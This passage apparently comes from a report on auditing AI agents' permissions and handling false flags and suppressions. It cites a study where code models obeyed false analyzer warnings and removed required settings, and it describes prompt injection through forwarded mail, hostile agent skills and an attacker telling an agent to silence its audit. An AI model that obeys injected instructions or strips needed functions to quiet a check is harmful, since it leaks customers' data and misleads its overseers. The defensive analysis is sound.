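Zelkova's answers about what a policy allows are exact, except when it cannot finish the calculation and returns "unknown". The definition of what is forbidden can still cause a false alarm. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), AWS considers a policy public if it grants access to anyone outside a small set of trusted accounts, networks and users that the policy names. Treating each internet address as a separate member of that set can make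 a policy look public, so the check tests whether the number of addresses exceeds a threshold (D'Antoni et al., 2024).

Many customers could not state their limits precisely enough for Zelkova, so Amazon launched IAM Access Analyzer in December 2019. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that the tool lists who has access and leaves customers to decide whether they intended it, instead of checking whether a policy is correct. Its findings must cover every request that the policy allows, be as specific as possible and be few enough to read. Among 165 of the more complicated policies in use at AWS, 64% produced at most a fifth of the possible number of findings.

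Users archive findings that describe intended access. For other findings, they edit the policy, and Access Analyzer marks the finding as resolved once the access is gone. The finding "this outside account can read these files" is true whether or not the customer intended the access, so users can dismiss it without calling it a false alarm. The paper does not give the share of findings that users archived, which would show how often the access was intended.

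Amazon's security team uses Zelkova more strictly on the company's own accounts. When a resource breaks a rule, the team's auditing tools open a ticket for the resource's owner and close the ticket when the owner fixes the policy, without a security engineer's help. The team can automate this because it has decided in advance what no internal policy may allow, such as public access to certain data.

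An agent audit could copy both approaches, but its input would be less exact than Zelkova's. The AWS policy language defines precisely what a policy permits, whereas an agent audit often has to rely on tool descriptions. If a description led the audit to report access that did not exist, asking "did you intend this?" would not help much.

### When an AI model receives the flag

In all these cases, people received the flags. AI models increasingly write or maintain software and receive the analyzer's warnings themselves. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models respond. In one method, Semgrep checks the program after each line the model writes. If it raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

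One set of tasks required a web server that accepts connections from any address, because the tests had to reach it from outside its container. Semgrep flags that setting, but the tasks required it, so every such warning was a false alarm. The models had instructions to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

The damage could look like an improvement in security. For the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that the testers could successfully attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and an attack cannot succeed against a server that nobody can reach. The share of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

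The models did not follow every warning. When the rule concerned web addresses that a program receives while running, which many of the tasks required, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases. On a set of tasks where analyzers flag most solutions, warnings raised this model's share of programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. An AI judge decided which programs were secure, and two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample of 50, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

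The study covered small and medium-sized models that wrote single programs, and Lunghi and colleagues warn that agents may react differently. They also did not test permission flags. If a model responded to those in the same way, a false flag would do more harm than it does when a person receives it. If a developer ignores a false flag on the support agent's sending tool, the agent keeps working, but if a model obeys the flag and deletes the tool, customers stop getting replies and the next audit reports no problem.

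The usual ways of measuring an audit are also unreliable when models follow warnings obediently. The models left the server setting alone in only 4 of 83 cases. If only ignored warnings counted as false alarms, that warning would have an effective false positive rate of about 5%, well within Google's limit, although it was wrong every time. Running the analyzer again does not solve this. In 12 comparisons on the tasks that analyzers flag most, guidance always significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings, but it significantly increased the share that were both working and secure in only two.

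Lunghi and colleagues conclude that warnings about required behaviour should not reach the model, because telling it to ignore them did not work reliably. They also suggest letting a model contest a warning by using the specification to explain why the program needs the flagged behaviour. Contesting a permission flag this way would require a written statement of what the agent is for, which many companies may not have.

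### Which lessons still hold

The lessons about presentation should carry over almost unchanged. A flag such as "this outside account can read these files" gives its recipient something definite to judge, and Amazon's tickets go straight to the person who can change the policy. Early delivery probably helps too, because whoever adds a tool to an agent knows when adding it why the agent needs it. But developers kept 80% of the permissions Google Play flagged, even though the warnings appeared early, in reports on test versions.

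Numerical limits on false alarms apply less well to permission audits. Coverity's 20% and Google's 10% come from settings where the recipient could usually check a warning by reading the code, but reading a configuration is not enough to tell whether a permission is excessive. A low repair rate is also weaker evidence against a permission audit than against a code analyzer, because the repair may remove a function of the agent that the company wants.

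Two lessons from code warnings may reverse for permissions. Warnings about old code deserve less attention because use has tested the code, but an old permission may deserve more if the project that justified it has ended and an attacker can still use it. Companies that sent warnings to programmers worried that too many false ones would lead the programmers to do nothing. With an AI model that follows warnings too readily, companies would instead have to worry about which permissions it removes.

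## Triage: deciding which flags need action

Triage means sorting flags into those to fix, those to accept and those to dismiss. One flag can take several people to triage, because the person who knows how a tool works often can't say whether the company approved its use.

### From flag to decision

Suppose an audit flags the support agent because it reads strangers' mail, opens customer records and sends mail, which might let a stranger obtain customer data. The flag should go first to whoever maintains the agent, since that person can change its configuration and probably knows why it has each tool.

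The maintainer has to find out whether the path can occur. The tool descriptions can't show this, because the audit raised the flag from those same descriptions. The maintainer can check whether the sending tool accepts an address, then call the record tool without the model, using one customer's ticket and another customer's number. If the record server rejects the call, the maintainer should still read the rule behind the rejection, because a different call might succeed.

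If the path can occur, the manager responsible for customer data has to establish whether the company authorised it. A maintainer who has watched the agent send addresses to a courier for months may wrongly assume that somebody approved it.

For an unauthorised path, the reviewers compare the harm a leak could do with the drawbacks of a repair. They need to know which data could leak, how many customers it concerns, and what the agent could no longer do after the repair. For example, limiting the record tool to the ticket owner's records might stop the agent from helping a customer with a relative's order.

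| What the reviewers find | Decision | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Software outside the model blocks the path | Dismiss the flag | The corrected tool description |
| The company approved this data flow | Accept it as authorised | The data, the recipient and the approver |
| Nobody approved it, and a repair is cheap | Fix it | The narrower permission and a clean repeat audit |
| Nobody approved it, and a repair costs too much | Accept the risk | Who accepted it and when to review it |
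| Nobody can tell yet | Keep the flag open | The missing fact and who must supply it |

AWS's *Review IAM Access Analyzer findings* similarly tells customers to determine whether the access in each finding is "expected and approved". Both conditions matter because, as in the courier arrangement, the maintainer may expect a data flow that nobody has approved.

Code analyzers also benefit from separate categories for dismissed warnings. Coverity lets developers dismiss a warning either as a false positive or as intentional, meaning that the warning is correct but the code was written that way on purpose. In *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams found that developers on five open-source projects had dismissed 5,529 Coverity warnings, 43% of them as intentional. If Coverity had offered only a "false positive" button, those projects would have greatly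 overstated how often the analyzer was wrong.

### When the backlog grows without limit

Whether a team can keep up depends on how many flags arrive each week (F), how many minutes each one takes (m) and how many hours reviewers have each week (H).

- hours needed per week = F × m / 60
- weekly change in the backlog = F − 60H / m

If the hours needed exceed H, the backlog grows every week for as long as the three numbers stay the same.

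A realistic value for m is 10 to 20 minutes. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, spend that long on each warning from a code analyzer. Permission flags may take longer, because the maintainer often has to wait for someone else to answer. The table shows what happens if 100 flags arrive each week and reviewers have 20 hours.

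| Minutes per flag | Flags reviewed per week | Change in the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | falls by 20 |
| 12 | 100 | none |
| 15 | 80 | grows by 20 |
| 20 | 60 | grows by 40 |

At 15 minutes per flag, the backlog reaches 1,040 flags after a year. If the team then cut the time to 10 minutes, it would need another year to clear them. Even at 12 minutes, the backlog would probably grow slowly, because reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

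Checking dismissals adds to the review time. At Tencent, a second reviewer examines the warnings that developers call false, to avoid missing real faults. In Du and colleagues' data, 328 of 433 warnings, or 76%, were false. If the 10 to 20 minutes cover only the first review, and the second takes as long, a flag that takes 15 minutes to review once would take about 26 minutes on average. The reviewers in the example would then review only 45 flags a week.

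Dividing the review time per flag by the audit's precision gives the time spent per real risk. If only 1% of the combinations an audit checks are risky, its precision could be 4.6%. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewers would then spend about five and a half hours for each real risk they found. Automatic filters can remove many false alarms before anyone reads them, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns that they may also suppress real vulnerabilities.

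### Unit 42's triage of a skill registry

The security research group Unit 42 has published the fullest example of triage for agents, covering 49,943 skills from a public registry for the agent OpenClaw. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the method, which compares the capabilities a skill declares in its metadata with those in its code and instructions. This comparison found 250,706 mismatches, including undeclared actions, such as reading a password, and declared permissions that the skill never used.

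At 15 minutes each, checking every mismatch would take one person more than 30 years. The team therefore used a program to sort them by probable cause. It first grouped mismatches with similar explanations, and about a third fitted no group or received no label for another reason. A classifier labelled the other 163,754 in two steps:

1. A set of 15 rules, applied in order of priority, labelled 45.9% of them. One rule, for example, labels a skill's undeclared ability to download a file, save it and run it as malware delivery.
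2. A language model labelled the rest. It considered all of a skill's mismatches together, because an attack may need several of them.

The classifier attributed 81.1% of the labelled mismatches to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The 81.1% includes 8,004 mismatches that it could not classify as either. Documentation errors were the largest category, at 38.2% of all labelled mismatches, and credential theft was the largest hostile category, at 8.2%.

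Wu and colleagues then assigned the skills to three tiers of review.

| Review | Skills that get it | Number | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security review | Predicted attacks with several steps | 2,490 | 5.0% |
| Review in context | Single-step hostile or suspicious behaviour | 8,389 | 16.8% |
| Documentation update | Apparent oversights | 28,940 | 57.9% |

In 70.5% of the top tier's skills, the classifier found one or both of two patterns: stealing data and sending it out, or taking control of the agent's instructions and then sending data out. A reviewer who can recognise these patterns can work through most of the tier more quickly.

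The predicted share of hostile mismatches varied widely with the type of undeclared capability.

| Undeclared capability | Predicted hostile |
|---|---|
| Manipulating the agent's instructions | 96% |
| Using passwords and other credentials | 56% |
| Using the network | 37% |
| Running programs | 12% |
| Reading or changing files | 10% |

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* argues that these differences call for a separate review threshold for each type. A single strict threshold would hold up many ordinary skills that read files, while a loose one would let through skills that secretly redirect the agent.

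These labels are predictions, and nobody ran the skills to confirm the attacks. Two people checked a sample of 150 mismatches to see whether the evidence showed that the skill had the capability, but they did not check the intent labels.

Some of the hostile shares also follow from the labeling rules. The highest-priority rule labels any undeclared capability to manipulate instructions as hijacking, so the 96% is mostly a result of that rule. Another rule labels undeclared credential use combined with outbound network access as credential theft. But a mail skill has to send its password or token to the mail server to log in, and the analysis does not record where data goes. A harmless skill with poor documentation could therefore be labeled as credential theft.

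The classifier seems to label too many skills as hostile. It rated 8.8% of the skills malicious, whereas ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, judged only 0.3% of its skills malicious in May 2026. ClawHub may have removed some malicious skills in the meantime and may have missed others, but the difference is large enough to make the 18.9% figure doubtful too.

A company can use the tiers to decide which skills to inspect first, but it still needs to triage its own agents, because an outsider can misuse a skill even if its author meant no harm.

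### Which reports Linux developers examined

Better evidence exists on how people choose among flags when nobody assigns them. In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler examined what happened to 2,125 Coverity reports on the Linux kernel from February 2006 to December 2007. Developers could mark each report as a true bug, a false positive or unsure. They marked 61% and left the rest untouched.

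Lack of time probably doesn't explain the other 39%. The first scan produced 981 reports, and the 76 later scans added 1,144, or about 12 a week. At 15 minutes each, all the reports would have taken about 530 hours. Split among the 26 developers who did the triage, that is roughly 20 hours per person over nearly two years.

The type of report was the best predictor of whether a developer would give a verdict.

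| Type of report | Reports | Share with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can never run | 266 | 82% |
| Access beyond the end of a fixed block of memory | 288 | 79% |
| Memory or another resource not released | 302 | 54% |
| Use of a pointer that may be empty | 505 | 51% |
| Unsafe use of a negative result | 42 | 38% |

Severity explains some of this, since access beyond the end of a memory block can create a security hole. Difficulty also seems to matter. To judge whether a function can return a negative result, a developer has to read both that function and the code that calls it. One developer admitted skipping reports that looked too hard to diagnose, or that looked false when he didn't know the code well enough to be sure. Permission flags are often hard to judge too, because an agent's maintainer may not know how the record server works.

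Developers also favoured newer code, giving verdicts on 71% of reports in files less than two years old and 54% in older files. This preference is risky for permissions, because old permissions may need review most.

Slower verdicts were less often clear. When developers took more than a year to reach a verdict, they marked 54% of the reports as unsure and 11% as true bugs, compared with 17% and 33% for faster verdicts. Developers may have left the hardest reports until last, but one of them said that a maintainer who doesn't respond to a report quickly is likely to forget it for good.

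Earlier false alarms also discouraged developers from giving verdicts. After marking a report in a file as a true bug, developers gave verdicts on 67% of reports in that file's next scan, compared with 56% after marking one as false. For the two types of report with the most false alarms, they gave verdicts on 72% of reports from the first scan, but on 37% and 41% in later ones.

Guo and Engler found that only 8% of the reports developers had judged were recorded as confirmed and fixed, and they point out that no policy required anyone to do this. A company that assigns its flags to named people might get more of them fixed.

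The missing verdicts may also make developers look more neglectful than they were. In Imtiaz and colleagues' later data, Linux developers gave verdicts on only 15.2% of Coverity's warnings but fixed 36.7% of the warnings by changing the code. Some evidently fixed the code without updating the database. A company counting the permission flags its staff have dealt with should therefore check the configurations as well as the triage records.

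### How teams set priorities

Developers say they choose which static analysis warnings to look at mainly by severity. For *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) surveyed 56 developers and interviewed 11. Severity received 35% to 49% of the answers about what decides this choice, depending on the stage of work. Team policy came next, with 27% to 31%, followed by the type of application and the make-up of the team.

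Developers' priorities also changed with the stage of work. They paid most attention to style in code review and to error handling in the automatic checks that follow. However, 78% used the same analyzer settings at every stage, so they had to pick out the relevant warnings themselves. One interviewee said that a team has to negotiate with its developers over which warnings to watch, because imposing a list is almost impossible. Another mentioned the effort of fixing a warning, which matters more as a deadline approaches.

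The behaviour of developers in Imtiaz and colleagues' five projects doesn't match these answers well. Coverity rates each warning's impact as high, medium or low, but in four of the projects the rating had no significant relationship with how long developers took to fix a warning. In Linux, the median was 217 days for high-impact warnings and 206 days for low-impact ones. The developers' own judgement was a better predictor of how soon they would fix a warning. In Linux, Firefox and the media player Kodi, they fixed warnings they had marked as bugs significantly sooner than others.

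Perhaps developers care about severity but don't trust the analyzer's estimate of it. A permission audit has the same problem, since it might rate every lethal trifecta as critical whether the agent can reach bank details or only delivery dates. The company could improve the ranking by specifying which data would do the most harm if it leaked and which tools strangers can write to.

### Grouping flags that share a cause

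Grouping flags by cause reduces the number of decisions. The larger support agent's 60 triples, for example, all arise because its 12 tools include private sources, untrusted inputs and outbound tools. The audit can report this as a single finding and list the tools. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need 15 hours to check the 60 triples but only three hours for the 12 tools.

Research on code analyzers supports this approach. *SWIRL* (2025), which describes a system for grouping warnings, cites a finding that reports about the same function or variable in one file are probably duplicates that a developer can handle together. The Linux developers already worked this way. When one scan produced several reports for a file, they gave verdicts on all of them in 46% of cases and on none in 30%. If they had decided on each report independently, with a 61% chance of a verdict, the figures for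 a file with two reports would have been about 37% and 15%.

A grouped finding needs to keep its list of tools and paths, because a repair may remove only part of the risk. If the company restricts four of the five outbound tools, 48 of the 60 triples disappear, but the finding stays open. Without the list, the team would see no progress and might conclude the work was pointless.

### What ranking and grouping can hide

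A group can contain both harmless and dangerous triples. Suppose all five outbound tools can reply only to the ticket's owner, and three of the four private sources open only that owner's records. The fourth opens any customer's record, so the 15 triples that include it are real risks and the other 45 are false alarms. A reviewer who judged the group by three randomly chosen triples would have a 41% chance of seeing only harmless ones and might dismiss all 60. Checking every tool would reveal the dangerous source.

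When reviewers can't keep up with a ranked queue, they may never read the flags at the bottom. If 100 flags arrive each week and reviewers read the top 80, new flags keep arriving above the remaining 20. If the ranking underrates one of those 20, the mistake goes unrecorded because nobody examines the flag.

A low-ranked category could still contain many hostile mismatches. In Unit 42's data, only 10% of undeclared file access and 12% of undeclared program execution were classified as hostile, but these are the two largest categories of undeclared capability. Together they contain roughly 4,500 mismatches classified as hostile, which is more than the total number in the instruction manipulation category, where 96% were classified that way. A team that worked only from the labels would also miss the 86,952 mismatches that have no label.

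Guo and Engler suggest showing developers the reports they are most likely to deal with, as Google was already doing. This should produce more verdicts, but it would give lower priority to the types of report that developers avoid, including those they avoid because they are hard to diagnose. In a permission audit, it could rank flags that one person can settle above those that require a call to the record server's owner.

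A team can test its ranking by reviewing a random sample of the flags it would otherwise skip. Suppose 100 flags arrive each week, and reviewers read the top 76 plus four chosen at random from the other 24. After a year they would have checked 208 low-ranked flags. If none were real risks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.4% of low-ranked flags are. Up to 18 of that year's 1,248 low-ranked flags could still be real risks, and the team would have to decide whether to accept that number.

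## How accepted exceptions accumulate and outlive their reasons

An audit raises the same flags every time it runs, including those a team has already accepted or dismissed. To avoid reviewing these again, the team records suppressions, which are instructions not to report particular flags. Suppressions usually accumulate, and many stay in place after the reason for them has gone, which is called suppression drift. The measurements of this drift come from code analyzers, but exceptions in a permission audit can go out of date in the same way.

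### What a suppression matches on

In code, a suppression is often a comment that names the check to switch off. In the Python analyzer Pylint, such a comment can cover a single line, a function or a whole file, depending on where the programmer puts it. Java programmers use annotations, which always apply to an entire class, method or variable declaration, as OpenJDK's *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression* points out. An annotation meant for one line can therefore hide warnings about the lines around it. Some analyzers also accept suppression rules in a separate configuration file, which can cover a whole project.

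The audit built into the agent OpenClaw keeps its suppressions in the agent's settings. Each one names a check by its exact identifier, and the user can limit it to findings whose title or details contain specific text. An entry can also include a reason (OpenClaw's example is "trusted local operator plugin"). The audit removes suppressed findings from its summary but keeps them in its machine-readable output. It also shows a notice that a filter is active, and users can't suppress this notice. If an agent tries to add or remove a suppression by running a shell command, OpenClaw asks for approval unless the owner has turned such approvals off. Without the approval step, an attacker who controlled the agent could tell it to silence the audit.

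At the cloud provider DigitalOcean, each suppression applies to one finding on one resource and lasts until somebody removes it. How narrow a suppression is depends on how much the audit puts into one finding. Suppose an audit groups the larger support agent's 60 triples into a single finding, and the team suppresses it. If the company then added a sixth outbound tool, the suppression would also hide every triple that included the new tool. Grouping flags saves time during triage but can make exceptions much wider.

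### A support agent whose tool changes

Suppose the flag on the support agent is false because its tools can send mail only to the ticket's owner and open only that owner's record. The maintainer suppresses the flag because that is quicker than correcting the audit's description of the tools, and records the reason as "mail goes only to the ticket owner".

Six months later, a developer adds a copy field to the sending tool so that the agent can include a colleague in its replies. If a customer now forwards a message with hidden instructions, the agent might copy its reply, with the customer's data, to an attacker. The next audit raises the same flag, this time correctly, but the suppression still matches it, so nobody sees it.

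Whether the flag comes back depends on what the suppression matches. A suppression can include a hash, a short code that is calculated from a text and changes when the text does.

| What the suppression matches on | Result after the developer adds the copy field |
|---|---|
| The check | Flag stays hidden, for every agent |
| The check and the agent | Flag stays hidden |
| The check, the agent and its tools' names | Flag stays hidden |
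| All of these and a hash of each tool's description | Flag returns only if the description has changed |
| All of these and a hash of each tool's description and input fields | Flag returns |

The developer here meant no harm, but a supplier can also deliberately make a tool harmful after a company has approved it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists these "rug pulls" among 38 threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol. It includes only threats with a documented working attack, in a laboratory or in real use.

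### How suppressions built up in Python projects

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted the suppressions in 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint. They found 7,357 in about 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one, salt, had 3,200.

To study changes over time, they chose ten of these projects at random from those with at least 30 suppressions and a long history. The number of suppressions generally rose as the projects developed. It sometimes jumped when developers worked through a list of warnings and suppressed the ones they didn't fix. The developers of dvc, for example, added 55 suppressions in a single change. Sudden drops often had little to do with reviewing exceptions. In dgl, the number fell from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files.

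The newest versions of the ten projects contained 1,873 suppressions, and 952 of them (50.8%) no longer affected any warning. Hu and colleagues call these suppressions useless. Their share was 3% in one project and 99% in another, so the overall share is a poor guide to any particular project. *Comments that outlived errors* (2026), from the company that makes the analyzer PVS-Studio, reports that 44% of 744 suppressions in the company's own code were redundant, compared with 12% of 2,215 in Unreal Engine, a large software package for making games. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a tool that removes redundant suppressions, but both figures fall within the range that Hu and colleagues found.

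A suppression can become useless without any change to the code it covers. *CodeCureAgent* describes a case where the analyzer SonarQube wrongly reported an unused field. A later version no longer reported it, so a suppression for that warning would have become useless. In Hu and colleagues' data, 99 of the useless suppressions named a check that Pylint's developers had since renamed. In a permission audit, renaming a check could instead bring back every flag the company had accepted under the old name, all at once.

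Developers rarely went looking for suppressions to remove. Hu and colleagues examined 23 changes that removed suppressions. In nine, the removal was a by-product of a larger change, in eight the suppression had become useless, and in five the developers had fixed the underlying problem. Every useless suppression they removed was already useless before the change. Some suppressions added to the yapf project in April 2015 were still there in August 2023.

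### Later warnings that old suppressions hid

A useless suppression does no harm until the code it covers changes. Hu and colleagues therefore followed 1,537 suppressions through successive versions and found 59, or about 4%, that began to hide more warnings than before. Those 59 hid at least 184 later warnings. In one test file, a suppression that had covered three warnings went on to hide 56 more, all about a different part of the program. The developers had probably never decided to ignore those. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who edited the file when the new warnings appeared was not the person who had added the suppression. The two edits were 231 days apart on average.

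Most of the hidden warnings were probably minor. More than a third of the suppressions in the 46 projects concerned naming and other conventions, and only 0.5% concerned security.

However, the method also misses some cases because it compares only the number of hidden warnings. If a developer fixes one suppressed warning and introduces a different one in the same place, the number stays at one and the method detects no change. The support agent's exception hides one flag before the developer adds the copy field and one afterwards, so the method would miss the change even though only the second flag is correct. The 4% figure therefore excludes the kind of drift that matters most for permissions.

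### Why developers suppress warnings

Old suppressions would be fairly safe if most suppressed warnings were false alarms, but two studies seem to conflict on how many are. Hu and colleagues found that false alarms were the most common reason for suppression, at 34% of the cases they examined. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) reports only 4% to 5%.

Hu and colleagues' figure combines two very different groups of projects. They studied professional Python projects by reading the record of changes and writing to developers. The rest were students' Java and JavaScript projects, and the students had to justify every warning they left unfixed.

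| Reason for the suppression | Python projects (206 cases) | Student projects (253 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 31% | 38% |
| Developer agreed with the warning but chose not to fix it | 49% | 9% |
| Poorly configured analyzer | 0% | 38% |
| Misleading message | 6% | 8% |
| Correct warning about someone else's code | 4% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 0% |

In the professional projects, developers most often suppressed warnings they agreed with, usually because they preferred their own coding conventions or thought the fix wasn't worth the effort. Among the students, 51 of the 95 false alarms occurred because one analyzer could not read two common JavaScript keywords correctly.

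Liargkovas and colleagues searched 1,425 Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They sampled 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 from code annotations, and two researchers read the code to classify each one. They counted a warning as a false positive only if the analyzer had identified the problem incorrectly, and found 17 in the first sample and 15 in the second. A separate category, which made up 40% of the first sample and 34% of the second, covered warnings where the analyzer had recognised the pattern correctly but had assumed something untrue of that program, or where the suggested repair would have been excessive.

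These definitions probably account for most of the disagreement between the studies. Many of the warnings based on a wrong assumption involved no real risk, so they would count as false alarms under the definition used for permission audits. If all the warnings based on a wrong assumption counted, the share of false alarms would be 45% in the configuration files and 38% in the annotations, a little above Hu and colleagues' figure. The false flag on the support agent would belong in the same category, because it is based on the wrong assumption that the sending tool can reach anybody.

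Another 27% of the suppressions in configuration files and 34% of those in annotations covered correct warnings that developers had put off fixing, which Liargkovas and colleagues call technical debt. In a permission audit, these would correspond to real weaknesses that a company has accepted for now. A company that treated all its suppressions as false alarms would overlook them.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

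Users of AI agents also build up exceptions in their settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a shell command. Users who tire of these requests can write an allow-rule, which approves all commands that match a pattern.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by hand as of June 2026. Five percent had a rule that allows every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code. An interpreter runs any code it receives, so a rule that allows it with any input is nearly as broad as one that allows everything. The user who wrote the rule may have only wanted to run one script without interruptions.

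If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of active users did so. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% had used a quicker method, either switching to a mode that skips the prompts or clicking "don't ask again" on a shell command.

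These allow-rules silence prompts while the agent is running and do not affect an audit's findings. They also let the agent take actions without approval that it previously had to ask about, whereas suppressing an audit flag leaves its permissions unchanged. A permission audit should therefore flag broad allow-rules. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that people write very broad exceptions and that these accumulate, but they do not show how many of the rules had outlived their purpose.

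Anthropic published the figures, along with an experiment on how paid testers respond to prompts, to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many users. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. Claude Code suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since such a rule would bypass the classifier. But the rule stays in the settings file and applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who wrote such a rule for a project in May and left auto mode in December could reactivate it without remembering that it existed.

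### Narrower exceptions

Narrowing the scope of suppressions is the remedy with the best evidence. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression had begun to hide more warnings. Suppressions that covered a whole file accounted for 34 of these cases, although they made up only 6% of the suppressions in the newest versions of the ten projects. Single-line suppressions made up 55% but accounted for only four cases. A whole-file suppression has more opportunity to hide something new, but the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

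Narrow suppressions still go out of date. About 46% of the single-line suppressions were useless, compared with 37% of those for whole files.

For a permission audit, a narrow exception would name the agent, the tools and the data, so that a new tool or a new type of data raised a new flag. OpenClaw does something similar for dangerous settings that users must enable explicitly. It reports each enabled setting as a separate finding, so accepting one does not hide the others. But naming the tools would not have helped with the copy field, because the tool kept its name.

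### Reports of unused exceptions

A program can find useless suppressions by checking which ones matched nothing during a run. In 2025, the OpenJDK project, which develops the Java compiler, considered a proposal to have the compiler warn about them. An analysis had found more than 400 unnecessary suppressions in the project's own code. According to the proposal, developers hardly ever review suppressions, partly because the warnings are hidden and partly because each suppression has to be checked by hand. Developers had added some of them in advance, for warnings that the compiler never issued.

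The new warning would be off by default, and it would err toward missing unnecessary suppressions rather than reporting necessary ones. A developer who deleted a necessary suppression would get the original warning back, and might then have no way to build without warnings. A suppression can also be necessary in one compiler version and unnecessary in another. PVS-Studio deals with a similar problem by comparing reports from different operating systems and deleting a suppression only if every report lists it as redundant. A company with test and production versions of an agent could apply the same rule to its exceptions.

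OpenJDK's experience suggests that occasional clean-ups are not enough. *RFR* (Cobbs, 2025), a request to review a proposed change, lists a dozen earlier sets of edits that removed unnecessary suppressions. People added new ones faster than Cobbs could remove them, and Cobbs concluded that the clean-up would last only if an unnecessary suppression made the build fail. OpenJDK was still reviewing the change in April 2026. Another developer tried the unfinished version that year and found that unnecessary suppressions had reappeared. OpenJDK then received a further patch to remove them from eight files. Pylint already has an option to report useless suppressions, but it is off by default, and Hu and colleagues found useless suppressions in all ten projects.

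Removing every useless suppression would have prevented only a small part of the harm that Hu and colleagues observed. Six of the 59 suppressions that hid additional warnings had been useless beforehand. The other 53 were still hiding at least one warning, so a report of unused suppressions would not have listed them.

Such reports may find even less in a permission audit. Code warnings disappear for many reasons as programmers edit the code, but a flag on a combination of permissions usually stays until the company removes a permission or the auditor narrows a rule. The support agent's exception matches a flag in every audit, before and after the developer adds the copy field, so a list of unused exceptions would never include it.

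### Exceptions tied to a version of a tool

Hashing the tool's definition would catch this change. In PVS-Studio, a suppression can contain a hash of the line of code it covers, so that it lapses when somebody edits that line. For agents, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that hashes installed tools to detect changes to their descriptions. Each *mcp-scan* whitelist entry records a tool's type, name and hash. Snyk's instructions for the successor, Agent Scan, no longer list a whitelist command. *mcpseal*, an open-source program, hashes a tool's input fields as well as its description, and blocks the tool if either changes.

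The sources describe these features but don't measure whether they prevent leaks. The table of possible matches suggests that the input fields are essential, because a developer might add a copy field without mentioning it in the description. A hash of the tool's definition also misses changes in the server's behavior. If the mail server began to accept extra addresses written into the text of a message, the hash would stay the same.

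This remedy takes a lot of time when tools change often. The support agent's exception depends on three tools. If each changes once a month, on different days, the flag returns 36 times a year. At 15 minutes per review, this one exception would take nine hours a year, and most reviews would concern spelling corrections or other harmless edits. A company could reduce the work by hashing only the input fields of tools it maintains itself, while hashing the whole definition of tools from outside suppliers.

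### Recorded reasons and expiry dates

The reasons for exceptions are easily lost. Hu and colleagues examined a set of changes that added 113 suppressions. They read the code, the developers' messages and any related discussions, and reproduced the warnings where these did not help, but they still could not find the reason for 36 of the suppressions (32%). A maintainer who inherits an old exception would probably do no better, and would have to repeat the triage or trust the earlier decision.

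This is good evidence for recording reasons, but neither study tested whether a recorded reason leads anyone to remove a suppression once the reason is no longer true. "Mail goes only to the ticket owner" would help someone who reread it after the developer added the copy field, but nothing in the audit would prompt anyone to reread it. If the reason is specific enough, a program can test whether it still holds. For example, before each audit, the program could try to send a message with an extra address and cancel the exception if the tool accepted it.

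Expiry dates force somebody to review an exception even if no program can check the reason for it. Hu and colleagues suggest showing suppressed warnings again after a certain time, since developers sometimes mean to hide a warning only temporarily and then forget about it. They did not test this, so the interval has to be chosen mostly by arithmetic. If a tool is equally likely to change at any time, an exception that expires every year will hide the new risk for six months on average, and one that expires every 90 days will hide it for 45 days.

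Reviewing 200 exceptions at 15 minutes each takes about 50 hours a year if they expire annually and about 200 hours if they expire every 90 days. A company could review exceptions every 90 days if they cover bank details or tools from outside suppliers, and once a year if they cover only delivery dates.

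## When frequent flags lead people to miss real risks

Even if no old exception hides a flag, the person who reads it may dismiss it out of habit. People often blame false alarms for this, because reviewers who have seen hundreds of harmless flags may stop looking closely at the next one. But false alarms usually come with other things that make people miss risks, such as heavy workloads, unclear messages and too few real risks to learn from. To test whether false alarms themselves cause neglect, researchers have to vary the share of alarms that are false and keep everything else the same. They have done this with other kinds of alarm, but apparently not with permission audits.

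### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

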